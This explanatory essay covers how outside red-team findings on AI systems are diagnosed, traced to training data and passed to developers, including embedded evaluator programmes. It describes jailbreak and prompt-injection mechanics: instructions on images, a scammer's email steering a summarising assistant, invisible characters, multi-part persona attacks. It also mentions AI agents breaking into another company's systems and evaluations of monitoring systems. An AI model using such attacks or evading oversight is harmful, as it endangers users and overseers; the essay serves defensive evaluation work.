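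An AI system can fail even when every part works as designed. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and the language model writes a crisis response. The passing complaint ends up as a formal report to the employer. An engineer who tested the language model alone would find nothing wrong with it.

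Different companies may also run different parts of the system. Neumann and Singh point out that one organisation may supply the model, another host it, and a third add the guardrails and documents, so typically nobody can see the whole chain. If a tester reports a failure to the company whose name is on the product, that company may be unable to inspect the model, and the model's developer doesn't have access to the product.

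### The guard model at the 2024 OLMo event

At the 2024 OLMo event in Las Vegas, a hidden detail of the setup could determine whether a jailbreak succeeded. McGregor and colleagues explain that the organisers had set up WildGuard, a guard model, so that when it flagged something, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse. A guard model can instead replace a harmful answer with a fixed refusal. Because OLMo still wrote the final answer, a jailbreak that could overcome the added instructions would succeed even after WildGuard had caught it.

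Participants did not know about this arrangement. Someone who got a harmful answer might reasonably have concluded that WildGuard had failed to recognise the request as harmful, and recommended training it on more examples. If WildGuard had already flagged the request, that training would have been wasted effort. The better fix in those cases was to change what the system did after a request was flagged, which takes a few lines of code.

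The staff judging the reports didn't know about the permissive setting at first either. No single report identified it, but they discovered it because they were processing so many, and they concluded that many of the reports reflected it directly or indirectly. *Issues and Trends in Causal Ambiguity Research* (Konlechner and Ambrosini, 2019) reviews a line of research that treats ambiguity as a possible trigger for learning, and this seems to be an example.

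The setting also affects what the event's results mean. The refusal rates for noisy prompts in the revised model card presumably describe OLMo and WildGuard connected in this way. A company that used the same two models with a fixed refusal might measure higher rates, and a tester who reported the card's figures to that company would look mistaken. For this reason, McGregor and colleagues recommend documenting the whole system's performance.

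After testing more than 100 of the company's AI products, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) warned in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that attacks developed against a model alone may not work on the product built around it. They also warned that testers who ignore the product's other software will miss weaknesses that attackers can use.

### Changing one component at a time

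The most direct way to find a cause is to repeat the attack while changing one part of the system at a time. For example, engineers might run a reported jailbreak 200 times on the original system and 200 times after each of three separate changes.

| System tested (invented figures) | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| As reported | 40% |
| With a different system prompt | 41% |
| With an older model | 38% |
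| With a fixed refusal whenever the guard model flags a request | 2% |

The first two changes made no clear difference. With 200 tries each, chance could easily produce a gap of nearly ten percentage points, so the engineers can rule out a large effect from the system prompt but not a small one. They would need more than 9,000 tries of each version to reliably detect a true difference of two points. That is rarely worth doing, because changing a part that only moves the rate from 40 to 38 percent would not fix the failure. The older model's result is still useful because it suggests that the latest round of training did not introduce the weakness.

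The last row shows that the guard model was already flagging about 95 percent of the attacks that would have succeeded, because a fixed refusal can appear only after a flag. The engineers should therefore change what happens after a flag, as at the OLMo event. If the rate had stayed at 40 percent, the guard model would have been missing the attack, and they would have needed to retrain it. The row does not prove that the guard model caused the failure, because the main model would still produce the harmful answer.

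Comparisons like this can also point to a weakness in how the model handles one kind of input. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts text and images. It usually refused to produce illegal content when they asked in text, but often complied when they put malicious instructions on an image. They attributed the failure to insufficient safety training for images.

Changing one part of a system at a time can miss the cause of a failure when either of two causes is enough to produce it. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong deadline in Spanish because it draws on an outdated Spanish page, but the model also learned the old date in training. An engineer removes the page, the chatbot still gives the date it learned in training, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the page was harmless. Testing every combination of changes would catch this, but a system of eight parts with two settings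 each has 256 combinations. Testing the 28 possible pairs of parts is more manageable, and engineers can begin with parts that supply the same kind of information.

### Fixes that cover only the reported prompt

Now suppose the engineers skip the diagnosis and train the model to refuse the reported prompt. They run that prompt another 200 times and it never succeeds, but 35 percent of the paraphrases they try still get through. The model has learned to refuse one wording, and most of the weakness remains. A team that retests only with the original prompt would close the report and tell the tester that it had fixed the problem.

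Testing a set of paraphrases protects against this and takes little effort. If the true success rate is 35 percent, ten new paraphrases tried once each have about a 99 percent chance of producing at least one success. If the remaining rate is only 2 percent, a 95 percent chance takes about 150 tries. The engineers must keep these paraphrases out of the training data, or they will learn only that the model has memorised more prompts.

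Software can reword an attack prompt hundreds of times, but it may preserve the wrong features. If the attack combines a persona, Zulu text and a preamble, a tester who suspects that the persona matters can improve the set of prompts by writing some versions without the persona, some without the Zulu and some without the preamble. Engineers can then use the same prompts to find out which of these features the attack depends on and to check whether the fix works.

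### What testers and engineers can share

Developers could tell testers which version they were using and which other components were running. McGregor and colleagues think such details might have helped their participants. The main risk, as Neumann and Singh note, is that an attacker could use a published safety prompt to write a jailbreak tailored to it. A developer can avoid most of this risk by showing testers a code for the exact configuration. Outsiders can't interpret the code, but an engineer can use it to rebuild the system as it was during the test. Contracted testers under a non-disclosure agreement could see the details themselves.

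A configuration code is of little use without a log. Diagnosis also requires more than the prompts and outputs that the software recorded at the OLMo event. An engineer working on the Spanish-deadline flaw would want the documents the system retrieved, its tool calls and their results, the guard model's decisions and the sampling settings. With these, the engineer could eliminate half of the possible sources without running any tests. Such logs contain private conversations, so developers have good reason to delete them after a while, and a report that arrives months late may have no matching log.

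Some knowledge can't be captured in a form or a log, such as a tester's sense of when to push a persona further and when to back off. In a joint debugging session, the tester repeats the attack while an engineer watches the internal records and asks the tester to explain each choice. Simonin found that the effects of ambiguity depended partly on the partners' experience of collaborating and how long they had worked together, so a first session with a new tester may accomplish less than one with a regular contractor. The closest public example is the individual help that the OLMo judges gave participants, but that help was meant to gather better evidence of failures, and nobody measured whether it made causes easier to find. Engineers' time is expensive, so sessions make most sense for severe attacks that the engineers can't reproduce or explain from the written report.

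### A diagnosis at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how a company traced a model's harmless behaviour to its source. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed its mentions of goblins asked that the investigation include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after GPT-5.1's launch. This didn't seem alarming, and the cause stayed unknown for several months. Use of the word rose again with GPT-5.4, and staff grouped responses by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

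OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". The reward signal used to train the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and the data for a later stage of GPT-5.5's training contained many examples with the words. OpenAI thinks this created a loop in which it trained models on text where earlier training had already made the words more common.

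This spread shows a limit of swapping components. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. An engineer who tested GPT-5.5 with different system prompts would have found mentions of goblins under all of them and might have ruled out the personality as the source. Swapping components in a running system shows what triggers a failure now, but the model may have learned the behavior from something that has since been removed.

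Goblins were also easy to trace because a computer can count how often a word appears. A word search can't find wrong deadlines or flattering omissions, so someone would first have to build a reliable way to recognise them.

### Tracing failures to training data

Researchers are developing more general methods for cases where the cause lies in the model itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes two ways to link a behaviour to training data. Verbatim attribution searches the data for text that matches the output. Gradient-based attribution estimates how much each training example changed the model's parameters and predictions, so it can find influential examples that share no wording with the output. For the Spanish-deadline flaw, a verbatim search might find an old web page with the wrong date, while a gradient method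 might find examples that taught the model to sound certain about dates.

These calculations require a lot of computation for large models, a problem that *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tries to avoid by working with a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity inside it as it processes text. The most convincing recent result comes from a related approach in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), which studied OLMo 2, a later model in the family that participants attacked in Las Vegas. The model sometimes complied with harmful requests it otherwise refused if the user added an innocuous instruction. Nobody had planted this behaviour. It appeared during a stage of training in which the model learned to prefer one answer in each of 378,341 pairs.

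They began with 150 prompts that set off the behaviour. For each, they took the harmful answer from the model after this stage and a harmless one from the model before it. They fed both answers to the earlier model, recorded its average internal activity for each, and subtracted one from the other. The average of these differences is a vector, *v*, that represents the change in behaviour. Subtracting the activity for the rejected answer from that for the preferred answer gave a similar vector, *d*, for each training pair. They then ranked the pairs by

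score = (*v* · *d*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*d*‖)

which is high when a pair pushes the model in the same direction as the bad behaviour.

The top-ranked pairs contained harmful requests for which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused, so the labels were reversed. An AI grader had chosen the preferred answers. Xiao and Aranguri checked the diagnosis by retraining the model. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers from 7.6 to 2.9 percent, a cut of 63 percent, while removing 30,000 random pairs lowered it only to 6.7 percent. Swapping the labels of the top pairs cut the rate by 78 percent, but swapping the labels of random pairs also lowered it to 5 percent, so the removal test is cleaner evidence.

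The study's method is close to what a developer would want to do with a reported flaw. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, and the paraphrases from a good report could supply many of the 150 prompts. A developer has the necessary training data and intermediate models, but few developers release them, so an outside tester usually couldn't use the method. Retraining costs far more than ranking, which is partly why the study covers only one behaviour in one family of models. The method also assumes that the failure comes from training, so engineers should first rule out the documents, tools and prompts as causes.

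Failures may be harder to trace when they come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit in a small model, then tested whether gradient methods could find the attempts he knew were responsible. A crude ranking of training steps by gradient size, which used no information about the habit, matched or beat the best method in two of three training runs. When he tried to identify individual attempts, fresh samples from the same trained model could reverse the result. The habit did have a cause to find, because removing the responsible attempts and retraining had weakened it in a closely matched earlier experiment. This is one independent researcher's work on one small model, but it gives developers good reason to distrust an attribution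 that nobody has checked by retraining.

Some failures may not trace back to a small set of training examples. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found that sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users, was so widespread in the training data that filtering it out would remove much of the data. Deleting examples can also have side effects. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that single training pairs routinely affected several internal features, and that some pairs had their largest effect on a feature nobody had meant to change.

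### Blocking a failure without knowing its cause

A developer might object that it doesn't need to know the cause of a failure, because if an output filter stops the harm, users are safe whichever part of the system was responsible.

When a filter can detect the harm from the output alone, the developer should block the output first and investigate afterwards, because waiting for a full explanation would leave people at risk. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whatever prompt produced them, and a leaked private key has a recognisable format. The filter will still miss some attempts, such as when an attacker gets the model to answer in a language the filter handles badly, but it may block thousands of jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet.

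A filter does little when the bad output looks like a good one. The wrong Spanish deadline is an ordinary date in a normal sentence, so a filter would need the correct deadline to catch it. A developer that has the correct deadline should give it to the chatbot.

The failure can also return in another form when the filter blocks only one consequence of a broader weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an email-summarising assistant that follows instructions hidden in a scammer's message and shows the user a malicious link. A filter could remove the link, but the language model would still struggle to distinguish its instructions from the material it is reading, so the next message could tell the assistant to do something else. The researchers note that a single weakness may need more than one mitigation, so a developer could remove bad links and also limit what the assistant may do after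 reading a stranger's email.

Blocking the symptom also leaves the cause in place for the next model. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The company added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The goblins are harmless, but a habit of giving dangerous advice would be just as easy to bring back if it were suppressed the same way.

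A filter that works well can make the cause harder to find, because users stop seeing the failure and stop reporting it. Developers can partly compensate by counting what the filter catches. If the count jumps when a new model launches, they know that the weakness is still there and has probably grown.

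## Weak ties between outside testers and developers

An engineer who can't explain a failure from the written report can ask the tester how they produced it. This is easy if the two have worked together before, but the tester is often a stranger who sent one message through a web form. Research on social networks suggests that weak ties like this one are good for finding new information but bad for passing on anything complicated.

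### Why weak ties bring new information

In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the relationship, how much they confide in each other, and the favours they exchange. He argued that the stronger the tie between two people, the more friends they have in common. If Ana is close to both Ben and Carla, then Ben and Carla will probably meet through her. Close friends therefore tend to hear the same news from the same people, while an acquaintance knows different people and is more likely to have heard something new.

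Granovetter called a tie a "bridge" if it provides the only path between two parts of a network. A strong tie is rarely a bridge. If Ana's close friends Ben and Carla also know each other, news from Ana can reach Ben directly or through Carla, so losing one of those routes does little harm. But losing an acquaintance can cut someone off from a whole group of people.

Granovetter's own evidence came from professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who had heard about the new job through a contact, only nine had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, while 30 had done so less often than that but more than once a year, and 15 once a year or less.

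This could simply mean that people have more acquaintances than close friends. Granovetter acknowledged the objection and had no data to rule it out. Another of his examples avoids the problem by comparing success rates. In that experiment, white participants had to pass a booklet towards a Black stranger through chains of people who knew each other. When the first Black recipient was an acquaintance of the white sender, 50 percent of the chains reached the stranger, compared with 26 percent when the recipient was a friend.

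A developer's staff and its regular contractors probably know many of the same things, as close friends do, because they read the same papers and know the same jailbreaks. The arts organiser from Tulsa who asked a chatbot about William H. Murray knew different things. But Granovetter also pointed out that weak ties are not automatically bridges. If 2,000 participants come from one hacking conference and learned their tricks from the same forums, many will report the same thing, even though each has a weak tie to the developer.

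### Why complex findings travel badly

Morten Hansen studied the search for knowledge and its transfer in 120 product-development projects across 41 divisions of a large electronics company. He measured the strength of ties between units and how long each project took.

*The search-transfer problem*, AcaWiki's online summary of the 1999 study, gives the study's two hypotheses. Weaker ties should shorten a project when the knowledge it needs is codified (fully written down) and independent (usable without understanding a larger system). They should lengthen a project when the knowledge is uncodified and dependent on a larger system. The results fit both hypotheses. Projects with weaker ties tended to finish faster when the knowledge was codified, and the effect reversed as the knowledge became less codified.

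A simple model shows why the effect can reverse. Suppose weaker ties save a team *s* weeks of searching, because they reach more places, but add *c* weeks of explanation for each unit of complexity *K*. The project's length then changes by *cK* − *s* weeks, so weaker ties lengthen it instead of shortening it once *K* exceeds *s*/*c*.

Red-team findings vary in how fully they are written down and how self-contained they are. Fifty Spanish questions with their wrong answers are written down and nearly self-contained, so a stranger can send them in a file. The UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is much less self-contained because it needs custom software.

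Crowds can still be useful when a developer wants complex findings. In the earlier example, a crowd of 2,000 had an 86 percent chance of finding a rare flaw and a group of 100 had a 10 percent chance. Suppose the flaw is hard to explain, and engineers understand it 10 percent of the time from a stranger's short report but 70 percent of the time when they work with a contractor. The chance of both finding and understanding it is then similar, at 8.6 percent with the crowd and 7 percent with the 100 contractors. But if the developer follows up on the stranger's report and works with them as closely as with a contractor, the crowd's chance rises to 60 percent. The percentages for understanding are invented, but they suggest that a developer should search through weak ties and then strengthen its ties with the few testers whose findings are hard to explain.

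Hansen's result supports the direction of the effect, but not its size. His teams were looking for knowledge they wanted inside one company, whereas a developer may not want an outside tester's finding. He also measured how fast teams finished a product, not whether they fixed a flaw.

### Trust and shared aims

Contact between outside testers and developers may not be enough to transfer findings. In *Factors of stickiness in transfers of know-how between MNC units*, Montazemi, Pittaway and colleagues (2012) pooled 31 studies covering 10,432 transfers of new know-how between units of multinational companies, and tested a model of what helps one unit put another's know-how into practice. The receiving unit's existing absorptive capacity mattered, and so did social ties, a shared vision and trust between the units.

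The study covers an impressive number of transfers, but its setting limits how far the results apply to red-teaming. Every unit belonged to a corporate group whose headquarters owned at least part of it, so someone could in principle order two units to cooperate. The study also left out knowledge from customers and suppliers, and most outside testers are more distant from a developer than either. It covered know-how, so it is more relevant to a subtle attack technique than to a leaked password. Models of this kind also rest on correlations, so they can't easily show whether trust causes successful transfers or results from them.

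Trust and shared vision are probably harder to build across a company boundary. More meetings may not settle a disagreement over whether to publish a flaw, but developers can still earn some trust by doing what they said they would with the last report.

### How ties stay weak

One-time events end before testers and developers can build stronger ties. At the 2023 DEF CON event, participants did not know whose model they were attacking, so they could not have followed up with its developer. Several of the people Singh and colleagues interviewed still valued the event for educating the public.

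Anonymous accounts protect testers from bans and lawsuits, but engineers cannot look up an anonymous tester's past work, and they cannot ask the tester a question if the account is disposable. A lasting pseudonym is a good compromise because it lets the tester build a record without revealing their name.

Findings that pass through platforms and organisers can lose both detail and the support of someone who can vouch for the tester. When Granovetter traced how job news had travelled, 39 percent of it had come directly from the employer and 45 percent through one intermediary. The few people who heard through longer chains were in much the same position as people who had answered an advertisement, since nobody along the chain was likely to put in a word for them. Similarly, when a bounty report goes from a tester to a platform's triager, then to a security team, and finally to the people who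 train the model, those people receive the information but have no one to tell them that the tester is usually right.

Non-disclosure agreements weaken ties among outside testers, because a tester who can't discuss a finding can't ask other testers to help explain it.

Outside testers often never hear what became of their findings. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people who report software bugs for money. Communication problems, such as unresponsive programmes and disputes, were the most substantial challenge they identified. Disputes over severity are especially hard to settle through a web form, because the hunter is thinking about what an attacker could do while the person assessing the report is working from a scoring table. The study concerns software, but silence should be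 just as discouraging to people who report AI flaws, and the severity of those flaws is usually harder to score.

Nicholas Boucher of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues had a similar experience with language systems. They found that unusual character encodings, such as invisible characters, could change how a system processed text that looked normal to a human reader. They disclosed the attack to vendors of commercial systems, most of which did not fix it at the time. Weak ties may not have been the reason, since the vendors might have understood the report and judged the risk too small or the fix too expensive. But a researcher who gets no explanation can't tell whether a vendor decided against a fix or misunderstood the report, and so doesn't know whether to send more evidence.

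### Ways to strengthen a tie

Developers can strengthen ties gradually, and the cheapest measures would help most testers.

A named contact is a person at the developer who takes the tester's questions to the right engineer and brings back the engineer's questions. Granovetter suggested that people trust a leader more when they know someone who can vouch for the leader and intercede on their behalf. A good contact can do this for both sides, telling the engineers that a tester's last three reports were sound and telling the tester that a long silence means the engineers are still working. The arrangement can easily fail if it depends on one employee, so a second person should know the history.

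Testers learn from status updates when staff have received the report, reproduced the failure, found a cause, made a change and retested. "We could not reproduce this" is one of the most useful messages, because the tester may know which detail is missing. Software can send most of these updates automatically, but the tester should be able to reply to a human.

In repeated rounds, the same testers return after the developer has responded to their first findings. A single round may not be enough. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts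 only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

With a standing network, a developer does not have to find new testers each time. OpenAI set one up in 2023, inviting experts from many fields whom it could call on for particular campaigns. Members can learn what a useful report looks like and apply that in later campaigns. But OpenAI told applicants that even five hours of work a year would be valuable, and someone who contributes that little still has a weak tie to the company. A developer can build closer ties through the network if it calls on the same people often enough.

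An ombudsperson represents testers inside the company. If a triager closes the Spanish-deadline report as a known issue, the tester can appeal to the ombudsperson, who checks whether the known issue was about Spanish and can have the report reopened. The named contact passes on information but may have no power to challenge a colleague. An ombudsperson who reports to the head of the product would have little incentive to challenge anyone, so the ombudsperson should report to someone with less stake in the launch schedule, such as a board committee.

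Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a process for one group of outsiders to escalate disagreements. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, can take disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. An individual bounty hunter could use a small version of the same process.

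The tie is strongest when outside testers work inside the company. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI's staff accompanied them, and their company-issued devices never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and OpenAI later told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use.

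A bounty form seems unlikely to convey 61 pages about the inside of a company's monitoring system. Even here, the transfer may be incomplete, because METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. It is also unclear how much the placement itself contributed. OpenAI was under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face attack and was expanding the monitoring system anyway, so it had more reason than usual to listen.

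### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months while employed by another organisation. They mostly assess the developer's safeguards and internal tests. This work is broader than red-teaming, but it is the clearest current attempt to replace weak ties with strong ones.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Reuters reports that he wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later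 that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent evaluation but did not say how it should work.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the same month, gives a useful standard for judging what followed. It describes employee-like access as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. It recommends that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

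Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. The choice was awkward because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has an interest in preserving the partnership.

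Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also listed SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator. EconoTimes adds in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

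On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, will look for models trying to undermine their own alignment or control. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help debug models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Its role therefore looks more like technical collaboration than outside scrutiny.

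| Placement | Staff and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 2026 | Two researchers, three weeks | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | Broad summary only; they could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six staff | "Employee-like", in Anthropic's words | METR publishes its assessments; Anthropic can require some redactions |
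| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six staff, four months | Selected models, training data, records of flagged behaviour | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Editorial control, subject to redactions; no results on internal-only models |

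OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

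This last restriction matters a great deal for knowledge transfer. Approved staff can answer the questions evaluators know to ask, but a chance conversation with someone on another team may raise questions they hadn't considered. Without these conversations, evaluators who work on site still lack many of the weak ties that employees have.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot as valuable work with credible partners but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI means to keep that commitment.

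### Closer ties and independence

Closer ties help outside testers and developers share more knowledge, but they also give the testers more to lose. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Their openness about this is reassuring, but readers still can't tell how a less cautious report would have differed.

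Some critics think the developer's control makes independence impossible. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual researchers and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine is right about the terms. Transluce confirms that its embedded staff are reviewed by OpenAI, which can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible before showing someone unreleased models, but a company could also use the same power to turn away a harsh critic, and outsiders would find it hard to prove.

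Close ties can also reduce the variety of perspectives. If Granovetter is right, evaluators who spend months with a developer's staff will come to know the same people and hear the same explanations. A few organisations also do much of the testing. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot it has may affect both companies.

The developer's own employees can also become wary of talking to outside testers. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if employees believe that talking to evaluators could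 get them fired, formal access to staff will be much less useful.

Outside funding partly solves these problems. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides workspace. Transluce therefore has no fee to lose, but it could still lose access, which probably matters more to a research organisation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as a lopsided power dynamic, and separate funding leaves most of that imbalance in place. It would help more if someone other than the developer, such as a public body or an industry fund, also chose the evaluator.

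Publication rights address the fear of losing access more directly, because an evaluator with a firm contractual right to publish depends less on the developer's goodwill. The most useful right may be the right to describe the limits of the work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This clearly improves on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

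Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, so if it finds a serious problem in one, OpenAI and the board committee will learn of it but the public will not. Published reports can also be heavily redacted. METR published a separate report in November on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. Both reasons may be sound, but readers who can't see the details have to take them on trust. Giving the full version to a body outside the company's management, as Transluce will do with the board committee, at least lets someone else judge whether the redactions were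 necessary.

A developer can also combine close and open testing so that it does not depend on one group for both knowledge and criticism. Embedded evaluators can study problems that take weeks to understand, while bounty hunters and academics who have never met the staff keep attacking the released product. When one of these bounty hunters or academics finds something complex, the developer can pay them for a few days of joint work and then end the arrangement. This costs much less than a permanent placement, and the tester's next finding is as likely to be new as the last one.

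The embedded evaluators could also help testers the developer doesn't know by reading a random sample of the outside reports that triagers closed and publishing how many deserved another look. The developer would have little reason to redact that number, and outside testers have no other way to learn it.

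## From an accepted finding to a changed system

Engineers can accept a finding and understand its cause but still be unable to fix the flaw, because someone else controls the part that needs changing. If the Spanish-deadline flaw comes from an outdated web page, the agency that runs the benefits chatbot can replace the page in an afternoon. If it comes from the model's training, the agency has to ask the model's developer, whose training team already has plans for the next version. If the chatbot has not launched yet, an executive could delay it until the answers are right, but may have promised a launch date.

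### Who owns a finding

A finding needs an owner who stays responsible for it even when another team makes the change. Otherwise the safety team may think it has handed the problem over, while the product team waits for a new model and the training team doesn't know the problem is urgent.

A fix also creates work and risk for some people while benefiting others. Correcting the Spanish answers uses the training team's time and computing budget, and a clumsy correction could lose the product team some customers. Most of the benefit goes to Spanish speakers who would otherwise have missed a payment, and they have no say in the developer's priorities.

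A developer can reduce this problem by agreeing on a threshold before testing starts, for example that it will not launch if more than 5 percent of deadlines are wrong in any supported language. The safety team then doesn't have to argue for a delay in the week of the launch. Ahmad and colleagues, who describe OpenAI's programme, go further and write that red-teaming needs thresholds set from outside, along with practices that make someone accountable for the risks it uncovers.

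### Pressure on red-teamers inside companies

*Organization Matters*, by Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li of Syracuse University, gives first-hand accounts of what happens to unwelcome findings. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, and used the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 people, 11 described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release.

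At that point, a serious finding threatens the schedule. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders (the "blue team") win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team got into weather-prediction software through a backdoor and paused the sensors connected to the AI system. Leaders had at first liked the fake weather disasters that the testers generated and thought they could use them to promote the product on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The weakness was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

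Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. The finding met resistance because it was serious and would have been expensive to fix. Nobody seems to have doubted that the attack worked, so more evidence would not have helped the weather team.

"Organisational mediocracy" is a term for companies that remove only the worst harms. One outside expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after whoever was worst. A company with this attitude might remove a banned word within hours but never correct a wrong deadline that no regulator has asked about.

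The third pattern, organisational inertia, affects what testers look for. A manager told one tester not to bother with attacks already documented online because he or she assumed the engineers would have fixed them, but a retest is meant to check whether they have.

Red-teamers also tend to have little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Such teams will find it hard to insist on a delay.

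The study is small, covers one country, and reports only the testers' side of each dispute. More than half of the 15 participants had been red-teaming for less than a year, and only two worked for independent red-teaming companies. An external tester has less to fear from a developer's managers than an employee does, but still needs someone inside the company to argue for the finding, and that person faces the same pressures.

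Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, when changes cost less and the testers seem less disruptive. This is sensible, though they did not test it.

### What happened after early exercises

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises from the first years of public interest in red-teaming: those on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the 2023 DEF CON event. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release a model.

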